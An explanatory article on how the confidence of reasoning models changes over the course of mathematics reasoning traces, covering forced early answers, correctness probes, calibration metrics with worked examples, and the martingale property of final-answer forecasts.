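# How the confidence of reasoning models changes while they work on mathematics problems

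## Reasoning traces, confidence and how calibration is measured

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working at length, in a reasoning trace, before it answers. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can read the whole trace, cut it at any point and inspect the numbers inside the network as it runs. At each point they can also estimate how likely the model is to be right. This estimate is the model's confidence. Calibration is how well confidence matches accuracy, for example whether answers given 80% confidence halfway through a problem are correct 80% of the time.

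Most research on the subject uses competition mathematics, because a computer can check a final answer against the official one. A common test is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has two papers a year with 15 problems each. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Another common test is MATH-500, a set of 500 problems in five levels of difficulty.

### A trace on one problem

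The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) includes a full trace from the training data of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from a Chinese company. The problem in the trace concerns n positive numbers a₁, …, aₙ that add up to 17. Sₙ is the smallest possible value of the sum of √((2k−1)² + aₖ²), for k from 1 to n, and the task is to find the only n for which Sₙ is a whole number.

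The model begins the trace by treating each square root as the hypotenuse of a right triangle. It adds the fixed sides, 1 + 3 + 5 and so on, to get n². After writing "Wait a second", it recasts the whole sum as a path from the origin to the point (17, n²), but leaves that idea half finished and uses calculus to get Sₙ = √(n⁴ + 289). It then writes "Wait, that seems too simplified" and checks the derivation in five steps. Writing m for Sₙ, it factors m² − n⁴ = 289 into (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289. Only the factors 1 and 289 work, which gives m = 145 and n = 12. The model puts 12 back into the formula and gets √21025 = 145 before giving the final answer. A short solution for the reader follows.

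Re-checking of this kind becomes more common during training. DeepSeek-AI counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" while it trained R1-Zero, a sister model that learned without human-written solutions, and the count rose five- to sevenfold. R1's chatty first-person tone comes from human annotators and a rewriting model, which put early traces into that style, and DeepSeek-AI warns that the tone reflects the company's own engineering. "Wait" is therefore useful for finding where a check may begin, but it is poor evidence that the model feels anything like doubt.

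Traces on harder problems are long. Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (*Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop*, 2026) ran four open-weight models on AIME 2025 under caps of 8,192 and 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words). Average trace length ranged from about 5,800 tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to about 13,300 for Qwen3-4B. Three of the models wrote "Wait" more than 20 times per trace, while Gemma-4-E2B wrote it about four times. A study that cuts traces at that word therefore gets many more points per trace from some models than from others.

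### How researchers make a model answer early

To find out what a model would answer partway through a problem, researchers copy the trace up to that point, append text that ends the reasoning and opens an answer, and let the model complete this trial answer. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, did this every 512 tokens on a side branch, so the original trace continued unaffected. They closed the thinking block and asked for a boxed answer, which the model wrote in at most 48 tokens, taking the most probable token each time. Hosseini and colleagues cut the trace just before each "Wait", added "The final answer is" with an opened box, and allowed 16 tokens. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes cutting after every reasoning step and once before the first, so that the series begins with the answer the model gives without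 any reasoning. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) uses the same method to hold a model to a token budget, cutting the trace at the limit and appending "Final Answer:".

If the reasoning in the DeepSeek example were cut just after the formula √(n⁴ + 289), the model would still give some value of n, even though it had not yet done the factoring that leads to 12. Such a value can be a guess. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) describes a competition problem on which the small model Qwen3-0.6B gave 80 as its final answer, although none of its earlier steps led to it. Guessing is easier on such problems because their answers are usually whole numbers.

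The wording of the forcing text could in principle affect the answer as much as the reasoning does. Zhou and colleagues checked this on traces that had hit the token limit but still gave an answer without it. Forced and unforced answers agreed on correctness in 85.7% of cases, and sampling the forced answer instead of taking the most probable tokens changed accuracy by only 0.7 points. These results are reassuring for averages over many problems but less so for single traces, since forcing changed whether the answer was correct in about one case in seven.

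Some studies let the model resume its reasoning from the cut and record its final answer. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) does this on selected AIME 2024 problems. The answers often settled quickly when the model was right and tended to fluctuate when it was wrong. Forced answers help estimate the probability that the trial answer is correct (the current-answer probability), while completed ones help estimate the probability that the model will end up correct (the final-answer probability). The two probabilities can differ at the same point in a trace.

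### Four ways to read confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model for it. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), for example, prompts for an AIME answer and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. Stated confidence takes only a few tokens and works with any model, but it varies with the wording of the prompt and can miss uncertainty present in the model's internal states.

Answer probability comes from the model's own output distribution. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and Hosseini and colleagues take the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the n tokens a₁, …, aₙ of its trial answer:

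confidence = (P(a₁) × P(a₂) × … × P(aₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.60. Their geometric mean is about 0.84. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, instead use the product, which is 0.58 here and shrinks as answers grow longer. Two papers can therefore report very different "token confidence" for identical output. Both measures require access to the token probabilities, and both miss doubt that appears in the working but is gone by the time the model answers. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests that this omission is why the probability of a single answer token reflects only a small part of a reasoning model's uncertainty.

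A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is correct from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the network computes at each token. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built one by first splitting traces at words such as "wait" and "double-check". They had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, find the answer in each piece and mark it right or wrong, then trained a two-layer network on the hidden state at the end of each piece. A probe therefore requires open weights and a set of labelled answers, and it can be wrong on problems unlike those it was trained on.

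Agreement is the share of independent attempts at one problem that give the same answer. Measuring it requires no access to the model's internals, but it cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. It also requires a lot of compute. Nemotron-Nano-8B, one of the models that Hosseini and colleagues tested, averages about 11,300 tokens per AIME trace, so sixteen attempts at one problem take about 180,000 tokens.

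Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model's token probabilities can be reliable when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. A claim that "the model is overconfident" therefore means little unless it is clear which measure of confidence it refers to.

### Calibration, discrimination and their measures

A confidence reading is calibrated when it matches frequency. Write c = 1 for a correct answer and c = 0 for a wrong one. Then for every confidence level p,

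Pr(c = 1 | confidence = p) = p

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Discrimination is a separate property, which is how well the model's confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Ten invented answers are enough to show how all the usual measures are calculated.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
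|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 40% | 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 10% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Six of the ten answers are correct, so accuracy is 60%. Confidence is ten percentage points too high in the top and bottom rows and ten points too low in the middle row.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin b weighted by its share of the N answers:

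ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|

Here the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.10, but the result depends on the bins. Merging the two lower rows reduces the ECE of the same ten answers to 0.08, and putting all ten into one bin reduces it to 0.02, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that papers seldom justify their choice of bins. This choice matters more on a test like AIME 2025, where 30 problems leave few distinct cases in each bin.

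The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²

A correct answer at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 40%, a correct answer adds 0.36 and a wrong one adds 0.16. The wrong answer at 10% adds 0.01. The total is 1.90, which divided by the ten answers gives a score of 0.19. Lower scores are better, and assigning 50% to every answer would score 0.25.

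The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the reported probability is the true one. If an answer has a true chance q of being correct and the model reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = q, so reporting too much or too little confidence worsens the expected score. On the ten answers, changing the reports of 90%, 40% and 10% to the observed 80%, 50% and 0% would lower the score from 0.19 to 0.18, so miscalibration accounts for only 0.01 of it. The rest comes from rows that mix right and wrong answers, and only a signal that better separates the two could reduce it.

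Discrimination has its own measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(p_correct > p_wrong) + ½ Pr(p_correct = p_wrong)

Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. A pair scores 1 point if the correct answer has the higher confidence and half a point if the two are tied. The four correct answers at 90% each rank above three wrong answers and tie with the fourth, which gives 4 × 3.5 = 14 points. The two correct answers at 40% each rank below the wrong answer at 90%, tie with two and rank above one, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 points. The AUROC is 18/24 = 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Halving every confidence would leave it unchanged, since it depends only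 on their order.

### Two ways to be misled by ECE

Suppose the answers stay as they are and only the reported confidence changes.

| Reported confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 40% and 10%, as above | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 60% every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 100% every time | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

A model that reports its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer has a perfect ECE, but that confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) warn of this case in *CALIBER*, so they report the Brier score and AUROC alongside ECE. The Brier score for this constant confidence is 0.24, which is worse than the 0.19 for the miscalibrated but informative readings.

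A model that always reports 100% confidence has an ECE equal to one minus its accuracy, so at 60% accuracy its ECE is 0.40. If the model improves at mathematics until it gets 90% right, its ECE falls to 0.10, level with the informative readings in the top row, even though it still reports 100% every time. Ma and colleagues note that ECE can fall in this trivial way during training, and add a positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy (0.06 for the original ten answers). This isolates overconfidence, but for a model that always reports 100% it equals the ECE and falls in the same way. A drop in ECE after training is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy and the AUROC.

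### What researchers believed before reasoning models

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, none of them a reasoning model in today's sense. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the letters matched how often those letters were right. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt, but got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. Models trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated, though a single temperature adjustment, which flattens or sharpens all the probabilities together, corrected much of the miscalibration on several tests.

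OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report compared calibration before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it for what became the common view that base models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training harms their calibration even where it raises accuracy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the finding about base models to freely worded answers, provided that answers are grouped by meaning. It also narrows the claim about post-training. In one family built on Mistral-7B, plain fine-tuning on example answers left models better calibrated than preference training did. Step-by-step reasoning could also break calibration. The paper's theory is that calibration depends on whether the model has the distribution of its possible answers available before it starts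 to write, which is hardly the case at the start of a long calculation.

Developers have since stopped publishing such figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none reported calibration.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), training that rewards a model when an automatic check finds its answer correct. For R1, DeepSeek-AI used 26,000 mathematics problems and left out proofs, which are hard to check. An answer that matches the reference earns 1, and any other answer earns 0. The company's algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model make several attempts at the same problem, 16 in one published configuration, and compares each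 attempt's reward rᵢ with the rest of its group:

advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. If the attempts are all correct or all wrong, their rewards don't differ, so the model learns nothing from them. Some versions, including the one Finlay and colleagues use, don't divide by the standard deviation. In the basic scheme, the reward has no term for confidence, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful derivation, and a wrong answer gets the same reward whether the model was hesitant or confident.

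The group mean also estimates the model's starting success rate on the problem, which is the share of fresh attempts it gets right. Finlay and colleagues argue that a confidence reported before the model starts to reason should match this rate, while a confidence reported after the answer should match the result of that attempt, 1 if correct and 0 if not. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the target before reasoning is 25% for all 16, and the target after answering is 100% for the 4 correct attempts and 0% for the other 12.

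## What a probability partway through a calculation refers to

Dividing 7¹⁰⁰ by 13 leaves a remainder of 9. By Fermat's little theorem, 7¹² leaves a remainder of 1, so a solver can drop factors of 7 twelve at a time. Since 100 = 8 × 12 + 4, only 7⁴ = 2,401 is left, and 2,401 = 184 × 13 + 9. The calculation involves no chance and needs no outside facts. If a model is 60% confident in its answer halfway through, the 60% can't be about the remainder itself, which is fixed at 9.

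*Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) describes this as uncertainty about statements that a person's information already settles, such as a claim about the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π. The person is unsure only because their ability to reason is limited. *Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them as it computes. If late digits of π are hard to predict, the algorithm learns to assign about 10% to the claim that a particular late digit is a 7. Similarly, someone who knows only that 13 does not divide 7¹⁰⁰ could give each remainder from 1 to 12 a probability of one in twelve, or about 8%.

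The probability can have a more concrete meaning for a language model, because the model normally picks its tokens at random. A researcher can copy an unfinished trace, let the model complete it many times and count how often it ends at 9. In some continuations the model may make a slip, such as dropping factors of 7 thirteen at a time, which gives 100 = 7 × 13 + 9 and leaves 7⁹, whose remainder is 8. If 60% of the continuations end at 9, then 60% is a measurable frequency that describes the model's own remaining work.

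*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) estimates such frequencies from 16 continuations per point, sampled with the same settings as the original trace. The frequencies depend on these settings. For example, if the model always took the most probable token, every continuation would be the same and the frequency could only be 0 or 1. Sixteen samples also give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 12 percentage points when the true frequency is 60%.

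Frequencies well away from 0 and 1 occur. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) sampled four attempts at a time from two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on problems from MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 comes. In 148 cases, one, two or three of the four attempts were correct, and Bulut drew four more for each. Of the eight attempts, at most two were correct in 55 cases, three to five in another 55, and at least six in 38. Choosing cases with mixed first results makes mixed totals more likely, but the four new attempts alone were mixed in 58% of cases.

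### One trace or many problems

Calibration concerns a different frequency, which is how often the final answer is correct across all the points where the model reports 60%, usually on different problems. Suppose the model reports 60% once on each of ten problems. On six of them, every continuation from that point would be right, and on the other four, every continuation would be wrong. The reports are perfectly calibrated, although none of the ten traces has a 60% chance of ending correctly. They would be equally well calibrated if six in ten continuations were right on every problem. Only repeated sampling from the same point can distinguish the two cases.

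The 60% is reasonable in both situations. A model that cannot tell the six problems from the four has no better estimate than 60% for each, just as someone who can't compute a late digit of π has no better estimate than 10% for each possible value. But the 60% then describes a group of problems that look alike to the model, and a better-informed observer would give each one 0% or 100%.

Discrimination has the same ambiguity. AUROC compares pairs of one correct and one wrong attempt, and Bulut splits it by whether the two attempts are at the same problem:

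AUROC_pooled = λ × AUROC_within + (1 − λ) × AUROC_between

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in nine of ten attempts and a hard one in one of ten, and its confidence is always 90% on the easy problem and 10% on the hard one. This gives 100 pairs of one correct and one incorrect attempt. In 18 of them, both attempts are at the same problem, so their confidence is tied and each pair counts as half, for a total of 9. In 81 of the other 82 pairs, the correct attempt has the higher confidence. The pooled AUROC is therefore (9 + 81)/100 = 0.90, even though the confidence doesn't indicate which attempts at a given problem succeeded. In a study with one attempt per problem, λ is zero, so a high AUROC can come entirely from telling easy problems from hard ones.

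### The three probabilities

A model's starting success rate is counted over fresh attempts, so nothing it writes during one attempt changes that rate. Two other probabilities do change as the trace grows. The current-answer probability is the model's chance of being right if someone stops it now, and the final-answer probability is its chance of being right if it continues. Zhou and colleagues call the first the "commitment" and the second the "verdict".

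The numbers below are invented, for a model whose starting success rate on the 7¹⁰⁰ problem is 60%.

| Point in the trace | Current-answer probability | Final-answer probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | 8% | 60% |
| After "100 = 8 × 12 + 4" | 50% | 90% |
| After the slip "100 = 7 × 13 + 9" | 5% | 15% |
| End, with the answer 9 | 100% | 100% |
| End, with the answer 8 | 0% | 0% |

Before any reasoning, the final-answer probability equals the starting success rate, because continuing from an empty trace is the same as making a fresh attempt. The current-answer probability is far lower, since the model can only guess among twelve remainders. After correctly reducing the exponent, the model still has to work out 7⁴, so an immediate answer is right only half the time, even though the full trace will probably reach the right answer. After the slip, the model can still recover by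 checking its work. At the end, the two probabilities are equal because the trial answer is the final answer.

Finlay and colleagues write confidence before thinking as P(correct | prompt) and confidence after answering as P(correct | prompt, trace, answer). Averaging the exact after-answering values over all attempts at a problem gives the before-thinking value. Partway through an attempt, there is a trace but no final answer, so anyone who reports a confidence reading from that point has to specify whether it refers to the trial answer or the final one.

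Substituting one of these quantities for another can cause large errors. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, prove that the ideal confidence in a fixed response is 0 or 1, while the ideal confidence for a problem is the model's success rate on it. On MATH-500, they used the correctness of one response from Qwen3-8B to estimate its success rate on each problem, with a mean squared error of 0.054. When they used the same estimate to predict the chance that at least one of 64 attempts would succeed, the error rose to 0.154. One wrong response leads to a prediction that all 64 attempts will fail, even though a model with a 20% success rate would almost certainly succeed at least once. A probe that they trained on success rates had an error of 0.013 on the same task.

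The starting success rate also depends on how many tokens the model may use. Bulut excluded the problems that Ministral-3 solved almost immediately and measured what share of the rest it could solve from scratch. The share rose from 0% with 1,024 tokens to 79% with 8,192. Gemma-4's share stayed at 10–12% throughout. Starting success rates and final-answer probabilities are therefore incomplete without a token limit.

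The difference between the final-answer probability and the starting success rate measures how much the existing trace helps. Bulut compared the two at equal total token counts on long Ministral-3 traces. In all nine cases with an exact match, continuing beat starting again, by a median of 31 points. The choice of traces favours continuing, since each had a high success rate at its last cut. But fresh attempts with 8,192 tokens reached a 75% success rate in 11 of the full group of 13 cases. The existing work therefore mostly saved tokens, and a longer fresh attempt could usually reach the answer too.

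### Why an exact forecast cannot predict its own next revision

Zhou and colleagues show that an exact final-answer probability moves in a restricted way. Let Y be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let Fₜ be the final-answer probability after step t:

Fₜ = E[Y | trace up to t]

E stands for the expected value, which for a quantity that is 0 or 1 is just its probability of being 1. At the next step, the trace contains everything it had before plus some new text. Averaging the next forecast over all the text the model might write gives

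E[Fₜ₊₁ | trace up to t] = E[ E[Y | trace up to t+1] | trace up to t ] = E[Y | trace up to t] = Fₜ

The middle step uses the tower property of conditional expectation. Averaging over the possible next steps, and over what may follow each one, gives the same result as averaging over all continuations at once. A martingale is a process whose expected next value always equals its present value.

In the 7¹⁰⁰ example, suppose the model next writes the correct reduction with probability 0.6 and the slip with probability 0.4. The forecast rises to 90% after the correct reduction or falls to 15% after the slip, so its average is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 15% = 60%, the same as before the step. If the average were 70%, then 70% of all continuations would end correctly, and the forecast should already have been 70%. The proof holds whether or not reasoning helps, as long as the model's way of continuing is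 fixed and nothing is deleted from the record.

At the end of the trace, the model has given its answer, so F equals Y and must be 0 or 1. An exact forecast of 60% will therefore finish at 100% in 60% of continuations and at 0% in the other 40%. It can't drift upward on average. The expected squares of all its later revisions add up to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the forecast barely moves for thousands of tokens, most of this expected movement is still to come. Some reversals are also expected, since one in ten traces with an exact forecast of 90% will end in a wrong answer.

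The confidence a model reports can end between 0 and 1, while the exact forecast ends at 0 or 1 because the answer is either right or wrong, whether or not anyone can check it. A model that can't determine whether its finished answer is right may report 60% and still be calibrated if, across many problems, about 60% of the answers it gives that confidence are right.

### The value of stopping

The current-answer probability, Aₜ, has no such restriction. In the example it starts at 8%, and after the next line it is either 50% or 5%, with a probability-weighted average of 32%. Aₜ is expected to rise by 24 points because the next line of reasoning is likely to improve the trial answer. Zhou and colleagues call the expected change at each step the drift. It is positive when the next step is likely to improve the trial answer and negative when it is likely to make it worse.

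The two probabilities meet at the end, so the expected total change in A from now on is Fₜ − Aₜ. Turning the sign round gives

Aₜ − Fₜ = −E[sum of all later drift | trace up to t]

The probability of a correct answer is Aₜ if the trace is stopped now and Fₜ if it is left to run, so stopping changes accuracy by Aₜ − Fₜ. After "100 = 8 × 12 + 4", this difference is 50% − 90%, so stopping would lower accuracy by 40 percentage points. If tokens have a price, stopping can still make sense when continuing would add only a little accuracy.

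Zhou and colleagues use two invented traces to show that the final-answer probability alone can't settle the matter. Each trace has two steps, and only the second reveals whether it will end correctly.

| | Final-answer probability at the start | After step 1 | Current-answer probability after step 1 | Effect of stopping after step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | 50% | 50% | 75% | gains 25 points |
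| Trace B | 50% | 50% | 25% | loses 25 points |

A perfect forecaster of final correctness would give both traces the same probability, yet the best decision is to stop trace A and continue trace B. Researchers often train models to predict the share of continuations that end correctly, which is an estimate of F. They would also need the value of A at the same point to decide when to stop.

### How often continuing loses a correct answer

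Zhou and colleagues measured the gap on real traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on MATH-500. In every trace that had a correct trial answer within its first 2,048 tokens, they selected the first such point regardless of how the trace ended, which gave 379 points. From each point they sampled four new continuations, with a limit of 4,096 tokens for the whole trace. They compared each point only with its own continuations, which avoids the selection that affects ordinary accuracy curves, where easy problems finish early and hard ones remain.

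The trial answer uses the most probable tokens, so it is the same every time, and the current-answer probability is 100% at all 379 points. The continuations ended correctly 96.4% of the time, so continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 5.2.

At most points (348), all four continuations kept the correct answer, while at 13 points at least two did not. Zhou and colleagues also looked at the 12 points whose original traces had ended wrong. New continuations from these points ended correctly 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% from the other points. The risk of losing the correct answer there was therefore about one in two, even though all 12 original traces had ended wrong. The risk also depends heavily on the problem. In a separate run of eight attempts at each of 367 problems, 3.4% of traces had a correct trial answer early on but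 finished wrong, and ten problems accounted for 40% of these cases.

The evidence on harder problems is limited. The same model made 120 attempts at AIME 2024 problems, and only 12 attempts had a correct early trial answer. None of the 12 lost it, but with so few cases, the true rate of losing a correct answer could be as high as 25%.

Zhou and colleagues then tried to separate the two probabilities by inserting a false correction into the trace at 90 of the 379 points. Each correction claimed that there was an earlier error and presented a wrong answer as the right one. Where possible, they used a wrong answer that the model had given on that problem.

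| At the 90 points | Trial answer correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | 100% | 94.4% |
| Right after the false hint | 32.2% | 93.6% |

After the hint, 64.4% of trial answers repeated the wrong answer, but only 5.0% of continuations ended with it. In the other continuations, the model nearly always returned to the correct answer. Stopping right after the hint would have lowered accuracy by about 61 points. After a milder insertion that called the answer wrong without offering a replacement, 91.7% of trial answers were still correct. The stable final accuracy is a finding about this model. The martingale property does not explain it, because that property covers only text that the model writes itself, and an outsider's edit could have moved the forecast by any amount.

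To set an upper limit on the gain from any stopping rule, Zhou and colleagues replayed held-out traces with an oracle that is given the correct answer and stops each trace at its earliest correct checkpoint.

| | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | 110 | 80 |
| Accuracy at full length | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Accuracy with oracle stopping | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Gain | 1.8 points | 2.5 points |

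Each gain is only two traces, and both 95% intervals extend down to zero. The oracle also used 39% fewer tokens, so stopping early in this setting mainly saves tokens. Rules without access to the correct answer did worse. None of the 44 versions that the researchers could replay on the 1.5B model raised accuracy while saving tokens.

### Testing reports for predictable change

The martingale property can also reveal errors in reported confidence without knowledge of the correct answers. Suppose a model reports, halfway through each of a set of traces, a 60% chance of finishing with the right answer, and its last reports on the same traces average 75%. At least one of these figures must be wrong. If the last reports are accurate, about 75% of the traces end correctly, and adding 15 points to the halfway reports would improve them. If the halfway reports are accurate, the last ones are too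 high.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this into a regression. For each question they take an early belief b, a number from 0 to 1, and the later change Δb, and fit a straight line:

Δb = β₀ + β₁ × b + error

The Martingale Score is the slope β₁. It should be zero, apart from sampling error, for a reasoner that updates as probability theory requires. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low beliefs tend to fall further, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. For example, if the score is 0.1 and one belief starts 50 points higher than another, its expected change is 5 points higher.

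Their tasks were forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and judgements of whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. None of these is mathematical. The scores for step-by-step reasoning were positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and task. They averaged 0.037 per reasoning step in forecasting, 0.086 in paper review and 0.103 on r/ChangeMyView. DeepSeek-R1 showed the least entrenchment of the models tested, but He and colleagues did not study reasoning models systematically.

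A positive score shows that some of the reported probabilities are wrong, but not whether the early or later ones are. Suppose that beliefs of 80% rise to 85% on average, and beliefs of 20% fall to 15%. If the 80% claims are true 85% of the time, the early beliefs were too cautious and the reasoning corrected them. If they are true 80% of the time, the reasoning added false confidence. The slope is the same in both cases. In forecasting, setups with larger scores in either direction also had worse Brier scores, which fits the explanation that reasoning added false confidence. He and colleagues report that this link did not hold for paper review.

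The beliefs also came from an outside observer, GPT-4o, rather than from the models themselves. GPT-4o read each trace and gave its own probability after every step. Its ratings correlated at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other judge models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people who each rated about 20 problems. This agreement makes careless scoring an unlikely explanation, but the judges could still share a habit, such as being persuaded by an argument that keeps supporting the same conclusion.

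Calibrated probabilities can also fail the test if information is lost between readings. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a fair coin toss and a signal that matches the result 80% of the time. A forecaster who sees the signal puts the probability of heads at 80% or 20%, but forgets the signal by the next step and says 50%. Each number is calibrated for what the forecaster knows at the time, yet the fall from 80% to 50% is predictable. A probe that reads one hidden state at a time can have this problem, since a later state may no longer hold information that an earlier one held.

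Their own probes failed this test. An exact forecast of the final answer would have no predictable changes, but on both the 1.5B and the 7B model, the output of the final-answer probe changed about as predictably as that of the trial-answer probe. Further tests could not determine whether lost information or errors in fitting the probes caused this.

In mathematics, the test also needs a statement that stays fixed throughout the trace, such as "the remainder is 9" or "the final answer will be correct". Confidence in the trial answer does not qualify, because it refers to a new claim when that answer changes from 8 to 9. It should also rise on average if the reasoning is good. Direct tests on mathematics are scarce. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports a preliminary one with the model OLMO-3.1-32B, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and the science questions of GPQA. The researchers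 asked the model for a series of thoughts and answers and compared numerical representations of them. The representations drifted in the early steps and then settled, and they settled sooner when the researchers supplied some reasoning at the start. The comparison measured how similar the model's thoughts were from step to step, but it did not directly test whether the model's confidence in an answer moved predictably.

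## Predicting correctness from hidden states during reasoning

Estimating the final-answer probability by sampling requires many continuations from each point studied. A probe needs far less computation because it uses hidden states that the model already computes as it writes. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2025 that a very simple probe can often predict whether an intermediate answer in a trace is correct. The main doubt about this and similar results is whether the probe detects something about the particular attempt or only the difficulty of the problem, since most attempts at hard problems fail.

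### Probes at intermediate answers

A reasoning model often reaches several answers to one problem before it finishes. After splitting the traces into chunks at words such as "wait" and having Gemini mark the answers, Zhang and colleagues merged each chunk that had no answer with the nearest one that did. Every remaining chunk then had one answer, one label (correct or wrong) and one hidden state e, from the model's last layer at the chunk's last token. The probe turns e, a long list of numbers, into a probability:

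p = σ(ReLU(e W₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂)

Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to fit the labels. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, the best version had no middle layer, so the probe was a weighted sum of the entries of e. In either form, the probe estimates the current-answer probability at answers the model wrote without being interrupted.

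Zhang and colleagues used five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and QwQ-32B. They tested on GSM8K, MATH, AIME and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. They report AUROCs above 0.7 throughout and above 0.9 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME, although one of their tables lists 0.67 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on KnowLogic. ECE was at most 0.10 in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (0.14) and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (0.13) on AIME, and QwQ-32B on MATH (0.13).

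Some of these scores are weaker evidence than they look. The AIME test used only the 2025 problems, and the researchers discarded traces longer than 30,000 tokens, so the score above 0.9 comes from 104 answers to 25 problems. On GSM8K, the QwQ-32B probe had an ECE of 0.03, but as a yes-or-no classifier it labeled nearly every answer as correct and detected very few of the wrong ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, they trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of every paragraph, with the correctness of the next answer as the label. Accuracy peaked at 79% at the end of a chunk. It was about 14 points lower a tenth of the way through, 10 points lower halfway and 5 points lower just before the end. About 77% of this model's answers in the training data were correct, so always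 predicting "correct" would be about as accurate as the probe at its peak. AUROC is therefore a better measure, and it was 0.84 for the main probe on this dataset. The test traces averaged nearly seven answers per problem, and many chunks re-check an answer the model has already given. The early signal in such a chunk may therefore reflect whether the previous answer was correct, not whether the next one will be.

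### Transfer to other problems

A probe is most useful on problems whose answers nobody has labelled. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested each probe on the other datasets. The R1-Distill-Llama-8B results show that a probe can keep ranking answers well while its probabilities become badly wrong.

| Training data | AUROC on MATH | ECE on MATH | AUROC on AIME | ECE on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
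| MATH | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| KnowLogic | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| AIME | – | – | 0.80 | 0.10 |

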